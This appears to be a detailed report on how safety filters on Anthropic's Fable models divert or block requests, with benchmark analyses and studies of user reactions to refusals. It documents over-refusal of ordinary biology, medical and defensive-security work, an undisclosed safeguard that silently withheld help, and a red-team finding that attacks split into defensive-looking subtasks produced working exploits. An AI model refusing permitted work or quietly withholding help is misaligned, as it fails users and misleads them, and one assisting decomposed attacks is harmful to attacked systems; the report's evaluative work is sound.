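In biology, the fallback model performs much closer to the restricted one and scores higher on some tests. The table gives percentage scores from the two system cards.

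| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 (June fallback) | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 (September fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, problems that human experts solved | 83.9 | 80.4 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems they did not solve | 46.1 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 51.8 |
| SpatialBench Verified | 69.2 | 66.6 | 77.6 | 72.5 |
| SingleCellBench | 59.3 | 58.2 | 61.9 | 60.6 |

All of these tests require the model to work out something from laboratory data, such as which virus infected a sample or which genes are active in which part of a tissue. In June, sending all of a biologist's questions to Opus would have lowered scores on these tests by between 1 and 6 points. By September, it would have lowered two of the scores by up to 5 points and raised the others, one of them by nearly 8 points. Being switched to another model is still annoying, but on these tests it did not reliably lead to worse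 answers.

Other tests in Anthropic's June card have larger gaps. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 8 points on working out what a molecule does from its structure, by 7 on finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and by 11 on questions about patents. Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 at reading figures from biology papers. Anthropic attributes this to filters that flagged the images, but does not give the size of the gap.

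The medical benchmark HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations written by doctors about patient consultations, paperwork and research. After an adjustment that penalises long answers, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9. Doctors who use Fable would lose the full 9.1 points of performance only if the filters blocked every conversation. The June card doesn't include a Fable score that would show how many they blocked.

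The September card lists a score of 63.3 for the older pair and attributes it to Fable 5. If Anthropic ran that test with the safeguards on and graded it as before, Fable 5 lost 2.7 points and, by the formula, about 30% of the conversations went to Opus 4.8. Both conditions are uncertain, and the card does not specify whether the filters were active for the older model. Fable 5.1, with its filters on and Opus 5 as the fallback, scored 62.1. Opus 5 scored 59.8 by itself, so diverting every conversation to it would probably have lowered the result by only a couple of points.

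### Outside tests in June

Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, so most outside testers can't measure the loss directly. They can instead compare Fable with other public models and record how often its filters interrupt. Both kinds of result varied greatly with the subject tested.

Fable 5 did well at office work and programming with its filters on, in tests by outside organisations included in Anthropic's system card. On financial research, it scored 56.3% in a test by Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work. That was behind Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash but ahead of Opus 4.8 at 53.9%. When the data company Databricks tested models on questions about old US Treasury documents, Fable 5 scored 57.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.1%. On coding tasks run by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, Fable 5 scored 72.9%, 8.6 points above GPT-5.5. The filters may have lowered these scores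 too, but Fable 5 still came first in the Databricks and Cursor tests.

*Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, an average of many tests by Artificial Analysis, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus answered about 8% of the tasks as Fable's fallback. The formula suggests a modest loss, since even if Mythos were 10 points better than Opus on those tasks, Fable's average would be only 0.8 points below that of Mythos. The ranking would probably have been the same with or without the filters, as long as Opus's answers counted toward Fable's score.

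The rate was far higher on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, where about 35% of tasks were diverted. With the same 10-point gap, Fable would lose 3.5 points.

Vals AI got the most striking result on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Vals AI counted Opus's answers and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. If both scores come from the same run, the 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that the filters blocked and Opus then answered correctly. Opus presumably got a few of the blocked questions wrong as well, so the filters must have blocked about 40% of the questions.

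Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions. Fable scored about 1 point lower by one method of counting and nearly 39 points lower by the other. The 1-point gap is reassuring for a student who wants an answer in the app, but it is nearly useless as a measure of Fable's own knowledge of science, because a different model answered two in five of the questions.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets visual puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, declined to test Fable 5 in June, probably because Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days and the foundation relies on unpublished puzzles. A safeguard can therefore prevent a model from getting a public score without changing what the model can do.

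The next table collects the shares from these tests and from Anthropic's own.

| Test | Model | Share that the filters diverted or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified | Fable 5.1 | 3.4% of trials diverted, 1.2% ended |
| Artificial Analysis tests | Fable 5 | about 8% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5 | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | about 35% of tasks |
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | Fable 5 | about 40% of questions, inferred from the scores |
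| ProgramBench, teams of agents | Fable 5.1 | 72% of attempts, under 1% of turns |
| ExploitBench | Fable 5 | 99% of attempts |

Most of these shares are well above what an average customer would have met, because benchmarks lean so heavily towards hard science and computing.

### How scoring rules change the ranking

A tester who meets a blocked task can count the fallback model's result, count the task as a failure, or leave the task out. Fable's Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores below show how much this choice changes the result. The first is the published score, and the other two are estimates that assume Fable did as well on its unblocked trials as Mythos did on average. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7%.

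| Treatment of blocked trials | Fable 5's score | Place among the four public models |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback model's result | 84.3% | First |
| Count them as failures | about 70% | Fourth |
| Leave them out | about 88% | First |

Fable loses first place whether or not that assumption holds. The filters left only 79.1% of the trials untouched, so Fable would have scored lower than Opus and GPT-5.5 even if it had succeeded in every untouched trial.

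Under the rule that counts blocks as failures, the public version beats its own fallback model only if

f < 1 − (fallback model's score ÷ restricted model's score)

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the limit is about 6%. The closer two models are in ability, the fewer blocks it takes for the better one to fall behind, although a handover also does the least harm in these cases.

Each of the three scoring rules has a use. Someone using Anthropic's apps normally gets an answer from Opus after a block, so the score with fallback best matches their experience. A developer using the API gets a refusal unless the request asks for fallback, so counting blocked tasks as failures describes the API's default behaviour quite accurately. Leaving out blocked tasks comes closest to measuring the underlying model, but it changes the test. If the filters remove most of the biology questions, the remaining test covers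 mainly physics and chemistry, and a fair comparison would require scoring other models on the same questions.

Ideally, developers would publish both the score with fallback and the share of tasks handed over, so that readers could estimate the scores under the other rules. Anthropic did this for Terminal-Bench 2.1, but its later tables are less consistent.

In Anthropic's September card, blocked tasks counted as zero for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to the desktop test. On AutomationBench, which simulates business tasks across many apps, they counted as zero only for Fable 5. When the filters stopped Fable 5.1, an Opus model completed the task. Fable 5 scored 17.05% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, and some of the improvement may come from the change in scoring. The filters would have had to block many of the tasks for that change to explain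 most of the improvement, and the card doesn't give the share they blocked.

Toolathlon Verified, a corrected version of the earlier test, has a smaller problem of the same kind. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% with its filters on, while Mythos 5 scored 79.3% and Opus 5 scored 80.6% with theirs off. The filters ended four of Fable's 324 trials, and Anthropic counted these as failures. If all four had succeeded, Fable would have scored 79.0%, so they might account for most of its gap with Mythos 5.

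Sometimes the labels are unclear. The September card puts Fable and Mythos in a single column of its main table and says that Mythos 5 earned its scores on OfficeQA, the Treasury document test, with the safeguards off. The June card gives the same scores, 79% and 67.1%, but says the safeguards were on. The filters probably block little in Treasury bulletins, so the mistake may not have affected anything. But it means that a small difference between two columns isn't good evidence of how much capability the safeguards remove.

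### Tests of Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The later outside tests in Anthropic's September card mostly cover office work and programming, and compare Fable with other public models. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first on a set of professional tasks, with a rating of 1853 to Opus 5's 1824. That 29-point lead means judges would prefer Fable's work to Opus 5's about 54% of the time. Cursor scored Fable 5.1 at 73.4% and Opus 5 at 70.0%. On Proximal's very long engineering tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1 and Opus 5 scored 0.52.

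ARC Prize had also begun to publish results for Fable by then. Fable 5.1 scored 97.5% on its first set of puzzles and 90.0% on its second, almost the same as Opus 5. A switch to Opus 5 would therefore have made little difference to an ordinary user, apart from the interruption. A switch to Opus 4.8 after a cyber block could mean a larger loss of capability.

Fable 5.2 moved ahead of Opus 5.5 again. According to Anthropic's product page, Fable 5.2 with safeguards on completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5. It also led on simulated robotics, by 64.9% to 39.4%. Opus 5.5 was still slightly ahead on one of two measures of office work, so Fable 5.2's lead is mainly in technical work.

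The same page compares Mythos 5.2 with an unfiltered Opus 5.5 in the restricted subjects. Mythos scored 76.3% against Opus's 67.6% on simulated cyber operations, 89.6% against 81.3% on rediscovering known software flaws, and 85.1% against 82.6% on designing proteins that attach to a given target. Fable users lose more than these gaps show, because Fable 5.2 still falls back to the older Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

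If the fallback models stay the same, each block loses more performance as Fable improves. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so in September sending a science task to Opus 5 lowered its expected chance of success by about 24 points. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, which raises that loss to about 46 points. Yet the overall loss on that test was only 0.7 points, which by the formula implies that the filters diverted about one task in 65. This estimate is very rough because the scores are noisy, but it suggests that Fable 5.2 kept nearly all of its ability on this test because its filters rarely diverted tasks. If they had diverted a fifth of the trials, as they did on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June, Fable would have lost about 9 points.

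## False positives in programming, security, biology and AI research

Fable 5's safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, according to Anthropic. The company counted every session in which a filter triggered, even if it stopped a real attack, so the share with a mistaken block was lower. Few customers are attackers, so most of the people interrupted were probably doing legitimate work, but Anthropic meant to block some of that work, and the share of mistaken blocks depends on whether those intended blocks count as mistakes. The figure also predates a stricter cyber filter that Anthropic added in July, and it leaves out people who learned to take certain questions to another model.

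An average this low is compatible with constant blocking in one field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of sessions concern biology and the filters interrupt 90% of those, but only 1% of all the others. The overall rate is then

0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.046

or 4.6%. Biologists would lose Fable in nine sessions out of ten, and Anthropic could still truthfully report a figure under 5%.

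According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, Fable refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing firm Vals AI. Yet when the firm counted every refusal as a failure, Fable's score on the firm's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

thezvi, who wrote a long review of the system card, hit the filters only when he asked Fable about the card itself. He argues that complaints about the 5% use the wrong comparison. Anthropic would not have sold the unfiltered model to the public, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting Opus all of the time. That is a good answer for most customers, but it doesn't help a virologist, who pays for Fable and gets Opus for nearly every question that matters.

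### Biology questions before and after August

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so the filter was working roughly as intended when "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (Business Insider, 2026) reports the same result for basic questions about cancer. A spokesperson told the outlet that Anthropic had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" to release the model safely.

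Osmani's *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* contains a developer's list of harmless requests that went to Opus. The list includes a calculator for drug-trial statistics, the question "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, code with a variable named DNA, and a question about Fable's favourite lobe-finned fish. Osmani also lists control theory and dynamical systems, branches of mathematics and engineering that need not involve biology.

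His explanations are less convincing than his examples. He thinks any text containing the letters "bio" sets off the filter, but his example, "dependency", doesn't contain them. He also suspects the government's export-control review in June made the filters more sensitive. That may be true of programming, but the biology filter was already this broad on the first day.

The most systematic outside test of the biology filter is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, undated study. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and gave them to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all 120. Fable's filters blocked 43:

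| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how many phases, such as liquid and gas, can exist together in a mixture of three substances. The total of 36% means little, because the tester chose the subjects partly for their closeness to the blocked topics. With so few questions, the filters may have blocked school biology more often than virology by chance, but the difference between biology and mathematics is much too large to be explained that way.

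The tester ran Claude Code from a script, and each block produced an error instead of an answer from Opus. According to the study, one such error can stop a larger job in which several copies of the model work together. A company that processes medical documents this way could lose far more than the blocked answer.

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the launch filter with a narrower one, which reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic expected the greatest improvement on coursework and everyday health questions, such as interpreting a blood test or understanding symptoms. It also expected doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical tasks.

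Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gave the blood-pressure drug captopril as an example of why these subjects are difficult. Scientists developed the drug by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request to do the same today would look much like a request to isolate a poison.

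Much of the 85% probably came from a changed rule. The launch filter covered nearly all biology, while the August filter covered harmful and dual-use work plus a safety margin. A question about cell division could get through because Anthropic no longer wanted to stop it. But the narrower rule also required a more accurate classifier, one that could distinguish a patient's question about an infection from a researcher's question about the virus. Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful and dual-use requests the new classifier missed, so it is impossible to say how much protection the company gave up for the 85%.

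### AI research and testing

Public reports about AI research contain more worries about false positives than documented cases. Critics quoted by Understanding AI feared that Fable's restrictions would keep academics from testing the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Much of their anger was about the hidden safeguard that Anthropic soon withdrew, but the visible filter that replaced it also catches harmless requests.

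thezvi's blocked question is a small example. The system card is the main document that outsiders use to judge whether Fable is safe, and Fable would not discuss it with him. He found Opus 4.8 a good substitute, and Fable did help with the draft of his review. It isn't clear which filter responded, because the card discusses biological weapons and hacking at length as well as AI development.

The best-documented problems affect people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's filters labelled science tasks in Agents' Last Exam "cybersecurity or biology" and moved them to Opus partway through. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a tester who didn't check the logs would have credited Fable with Opus's results.

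Fable had a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks had a pass rate of 17.6%. The filters mostly picked out science tasks, which may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure the harm from switching.

Safety researchers have a more basic problem if they want to check independently how much Fable knows about dangerous biology or hacking. The filters are meant to stop such questions, so the researchers mostly get refusals or learn about Opus instead of Fable. Under Anthropic's rules these blocks are correct, even though the purpose is harmless and the public would benefit from the answer.

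### Defensive security work

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how much they would help an attacker. Prohibited uses are at one end, benign uses such as fixing a known flaw are at the other, and dual-use work is in between. The public version of Fable blocks high-risk dual-use work.

At launch, Fable 5 also blocked searches for unknown flaws in source code. A volunteer who maintained a widely used program could not use Fable to check it for weaknesses before criminals did so with another tool. The rule was deliberate, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have blocked the volunteer's request.

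The filters also blocked work that Anthropic had meant to allow. According to Anthropic's September system card, they now triggered less often when users were writing secure code, repairing known flaws, responding to a break-in, containing it, or configuring defences. A false positive can be especially harmful during a break-in, because the intruder may be active while the defender rewords the request.

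Anthropic measured such mistakes on a sample of cyber-related traffic from customers of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions, and Anthropic compared how much of this traffic each model's safeguards blocked. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

Real traffic makes this a better test than invented prompts would, but the test probably understates the problem. The sample did not include security workers who had already stopped using Claude. The grader also worked from Anthropic's policy, as the classifier does. If both tend to mistake the same kind of defensive session for an attack, the grader would have left those sessions out, and blocking them would not count as a mistake.

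Whether a security question is refused depends a good deal on its wording and context. Fable answered all 15 computer-security questions in the small exam test, so the filters evidently allowed questions about general concepts. Vals AI, however, recorded refusals on nearly all of its cybersecurity questions, perhaps because they were closer to practical hacking, which the filters target.

Almost none of the blocking comes from the model itself. With the extra filters off, Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's sensitive but harmless prompts through the API and 0.34% of them on claude.ai. Those prompts cover many subjects besides security, so a specialist might still encounter refusals. Still, these low rates strongly suggest that retuning the filters would help more than retraining the model.

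In Anthropic's cyber-related tests with Claude Code, Sonnet 5, a smaller model, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A defender who switches to a cheaper model to avoid Fable's filters may therefore find that the model itself refuses some harmless requests.

### The June suspension and its effect on programmers

Within three days of Fable 5's release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) describes the technique as the reason for the controls, and Anthropic's account gives the same order of events.

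The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

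The fix caused more mistaken blocks during routine coding and debugging, a poor trade if Anthropic was right that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic worked closely with the government on the fix but does not say whether the government required it. Both products were off the market, so the company had an obvious reason to close the gap quickly, even if programmers were wrongly blocked more often.

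Anthropic has since proposed a more consistent way to judge such reports and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability. A shared scale might have led to a milder response, though the proposal doesn't require governments to use it.

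An outside test showed the effect on programming. Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, ran its benchmarks on Fable 5 before the suspension and again after the model returned. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives these scores as percentages of tasks completed on the first attempt. The June average is calculated from the two scores above it.

| Test | June | After the return | Change |
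|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging from records of a running system | 69.67 | 50.33 | −19.3 |
| Connecting several services into one system | 61.33 | 59.33 | −2.0 |
| Average of the two (APEX-SWE) | 65.5 | 54.8 | −10.7 |
| Professional-services tasks (APEX-Agents) | 43.6 | 43.3 | −0.3 |

Almost all of the loss was in debugging. Mercor attributes it to the new classifier, which is plausible because finding out why a program fails resembles looking for a flaw to exploit. Scores on the professional-services tasks barely moved, which suggests that Fable had not become worse in general.

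The 19-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 300 attempts at each kind of programming task, and with that many attempts, random variation would typically shift the difference by about 4 points.

The size of the fall, 10.7 points, is harder to explain. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 20 points below Fable's June average. If Opus had taken over the blocked tasks and done as well as usual, the new classifier would have had to divert about half of the programming tasks to cause that loss. If blocked tasks counted as failures, blocking about 28% of the debugging tasks would have been enough. Mercor doesn't report how many tasks were blocked, so it isn't possible to choose between these explanations. Opus may also have done worse than usual when it took over partway through a task.

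Fable 5 still came first on the programming leaderboard, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8, but its lead had shrunk by about half. Someone who mainly debugs live systems would have lost more than that average suggests.

### Fewer cyber blocks in Fable 5.1

By September, the interruptions had become a commercial problem. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in the Axios article *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that with Fable 5.1, Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session on average than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

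Kelly also presents this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Anthropic had changed its rules at the same time to let everyone use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Interventions that stopped because of that change had not necessarily been classifier mistakes.

How much the 60% reduction helps an ordinary programmer depends on which interruptions it removed, and Anthropic has not published that breakdown. Suppose, for illustration, that the filters used to interrupt a group of users 100 times a week and now interrupt them 40 times, with 20 of the interruptions in each period for forbidden attack code. If 50 of the original interruptions were for source-code searches, the new rule removed those 50, and mistaken interruptions of harmless coding fell only from 30 to 20. If only 10 were for such searches, mistaken interruptions fell from 70 to 20.

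Its system card reports separate tests relevant to the two changes. Fable 5.1 blocked defensive searches for vulnerabilities, where the rule changed, less often than Fable 5 and about as often as Opus 5. It also blocked secure coding, patching and similar work significantly less often than Fable 5. The old rule already allowed that work, so this result is better evidence that the classifier became more accurate.

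Even there, Anthropic gives its revised policy some of the credit. This makes sense because repairing a flaw and searching for one involve reading much the same code. While the policy forbade searching, the classifier had to tell the two apart. Once Anthropic allowed searching, the activities still forbidden were less like everyday programming, so an equally good classifier would make fewer mistakes there.

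Anthropic's wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 had the opposite effect. Fable also continued to block searches for vulnerabilities in binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. Anthropic considers these searches more useful to attackers, who often have no source code. But a hospital checking a program it bought usually has no source code either.

The baseline for the 60% is also unclear, because the quoted wording refers to Fable 5's previous safeguards without specifying a version. The classifier added in July had increased the number of blocks, so part of September's improvement may have only reversed that increase. For example, if the July classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, which is only 40% below the launch level. The system card's separate claim of fewer false positives uses the filters at launch as its baseline.

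Later scores from Mercor suggest a partial recovery. In *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, Fable 5.1 scored 59.0% on debugging, compared with 54.2% for Fable 5 and 63.5% for Opus 5. On connecting services, Fable 5.1 scored 68.1%, ahead of Opus 5 at 64.0%. We would expect Fable 5.1 to trail only on debugging if filters were still interrupting that work. Fable 5's debugging score is about 4 points higher here than in Mercor's July comparison, so the test or the filters had probably changed, and comparing these scores directly with June's 69.67% would be risky.

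The new rule does not seem to have made Fable much more useful to attackers. In Anthropic's automated attack tests, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to misuse as Fable 5. Testers at Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get it to reproduce known exploits and never got a complete one from Fable alone. But they found they could split an attack into tasks that each looked defensive or educational, all of which Anthropic's policy allows.

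Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results without Fable. Still, the sessions show why a rule that permits defensive work always carries some risk, since an attacker can ask for the same work.

The handling of medical and biology questions did not improve again in September. Axios lists 85% fewer biology interventions among the changes that came with Fable 5.1, but the system card says Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so the figure almost certainly refers to the August reduction.

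### Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block safe prompts, according to Anthropic's figures in Deutscher's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (2026). This is closer to a measure of accuracy than September's 60%, which covered all interventions, not just mistaken ones.

The two reductions can't be multiplied to give an 82% fall in mistakes since the summer. The September figure covers only cyber interventions in Claude Code and includes the effect of the new rule. Deutscher gives the November figure for safe prompts in general, so it depends on which prompts Anthropic counts as safe. Fable 5.2 still blocks most research biology requests and many cybersecurity requests, so a virologist could see no improvement.

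## How users judge the restrictions

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.2 show fewer mistaken blocks, but they don't measure how much the remaining ones bother people. A block might delay one user by a few seconds and lead another to cancel a subscription.

Researchers can ask people to vote between two answers, but the votes show only which answer people prefer, not whether they would keep paying for it. In a controlled study, researchers can change the refusal and keep everything else the same, though participants usually have nothing at stake. Surveys can reach customers who never complain. Usage and cancellation figures record what customers do, but customers may leave because of the price, or stay because they like the alternatives even less.

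Complaints on social media can show that a problem exists, since anyone can retry the blocked question. They don't show how common it is, because people who get a good answer rarely post about it and angry people may post many times. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from a protest over one of OpenAI's models. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each.

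### Votes on refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, see answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, 88% accurate in testing, to label the rest. He distinguished ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, such as when a model can't look up today's gold price.

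| Type of answer | Votes won overall | Votes won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Users punished ethical refusals more than technical ones. Even after Pasch adjusted for the models, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the request, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21. He suggests that users read an ethical refusal as a judgment of their intentions, and a technical one as only an admission of a limitation. This is plausible, but the votes don't record people's reasons, and the two kinds of refusal follow different kinds of request.

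About 70% of the ethical refusals came in response to requests that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the votes on those requests and 11% on the flagged ones, so voters were slightly more forgiving when a request was clearly sensitive. Some voters presumably wanted the harmful answer, so a low vote share doesn't prove that the model should have answered.

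Chatbot Arena probably makes refusals look worse than an ordinary app would, because voters often see another model's full answer beside the refusal. By contrast, a Fable user who gets a substitute answer from Opus doesn't see what Fable would have written.

Answers with a caveat did much better than refusals in the votes, which gives some support to Anthropic's decision to replace refusals with fallback. The votes also suggest that developers should not rely on AI graders to estimate how annoying a refusal is. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than people did, but found no such difference for technical refusals.

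Some users may accept a weaker model to avoid being refused. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the same site, now called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect which model users choose. They found that the stricter policies of proprietary models let lower-quality open models compete for risky requests. They did not count how many customers left.

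### Wording and partial help

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how the form of a refusal affects people's reactions. Their 480 participants rated 3,840 answers to questions that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The researchers told participants which motive to imagine and showed them one of five prepared answers: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, a partial answer or a full one.

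People liked the full answer best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Partial answers came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Overall, the motive made almost no difference to the ratings.

However, the partial answers in this study were "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no mention that anything had been withheld. Participants may have liked them partly because they did not notice a refusal. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on AI development also withheld help without telling the user, and many developers were furious when they learned of it. Each exchange in the experiment ended after one answer, so it could not show how people would feel about a vague answer once they discovered the reason for it. If a partial answer came with a clear notice of its limits, people might rate it lower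 at first but not lose trust later. Zheng and colleagues did not test this kind of answer.

Developers aren't training for users' preference for partial answers. Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models and found that they seldom gave partial answers. Reward models often ranked these answers lowest.

### How often a model refuses

An explanation seems to help only when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared answers. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were false.

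Participants rated unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a five-point scale. A short reason raised the rating to 1.91 among people who saw two refusals, but only to 1.41 among those who saw four, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. This is another reason to expect users to prefer a substitute answer to none, and a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of quality. An Opus answer with a subtle mistake might please a user more than a refusal that sent them to a better source.

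The stated reason for the refusals in this experiment was missing or conflicting information, not safety. If people react to safety refusals in the same way, Fable's notices should help most with users who rarely see them and do little for a virologist who is blocked all day.

### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied behaviour instead of ratings, using conversation logs from 15 older models. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, which comes close to an experiment. He also adjusted for the content and riskiness of the requests.

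He analysed some models on more than one collection of conversations, and 13 combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. He found no clear effect in the other six.

The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users of Koala, an open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the estimate fell to 3 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the answer is, so a company that only compares blocked and unblocked users could greatly overestimate the harm from its filters.

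The effect of a refusal also depends on who is using the model. Refusals by the same GPT-4o model made users less likely to continue the conversation, by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky requests. Some users who continue are still dissatisfied. In risky conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. High usage can therefore include many frustrated attempts to get past a filter.

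These logs mostly come from research sites that attract enthusiasts, and Kireyev measured only whether a conversation continued. Someone who abandons one question may still renew a subscription, so the percentages can't be used to predict cancellations of Fable.

### The GPT-4o protests

The best-documented protest against model switching began in September 2025 over GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Many users were attached to the model's conversational style. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August, but restored the model within days after an outcry.

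OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The Decoder reports that the company first presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Late that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a broader rule covering "sensitive and emotional topics". In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

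Paying subscribers objected that they were being switched from the model they had chosen to another without clear notice, and one called the model menu "basically UI theater". They could not turn the switching off, according to Nield in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

The substitute was GPT-5 or a reasoning model that OpenAI had designed to handle such conversations with more care. These users felt worse off even though, by OpenAI's account, the newer model was better suited to the subject. A company can't assume that people will accept a substitute just because it does well on tests.

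It is hard to tell how much of the wider protest was about safety routing. Wu's collection covers only posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 7.9% were mainly about routing, changed settings, safety mechanisms or similar interventions. More were about trust in OpenAI (15.3%) or experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Posting peaked around the model's final retirement in February, so the reaction to routing alone was much smaller than the whole protest.

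In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the earlier removal in August using 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About half of the posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed" demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the other posts. Only 31 posts used such language, so the result is tentative. It fits the psychological theory of reactance, in which people resist more when someone openly takes away a choice they had.

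### The reception of Fable 5

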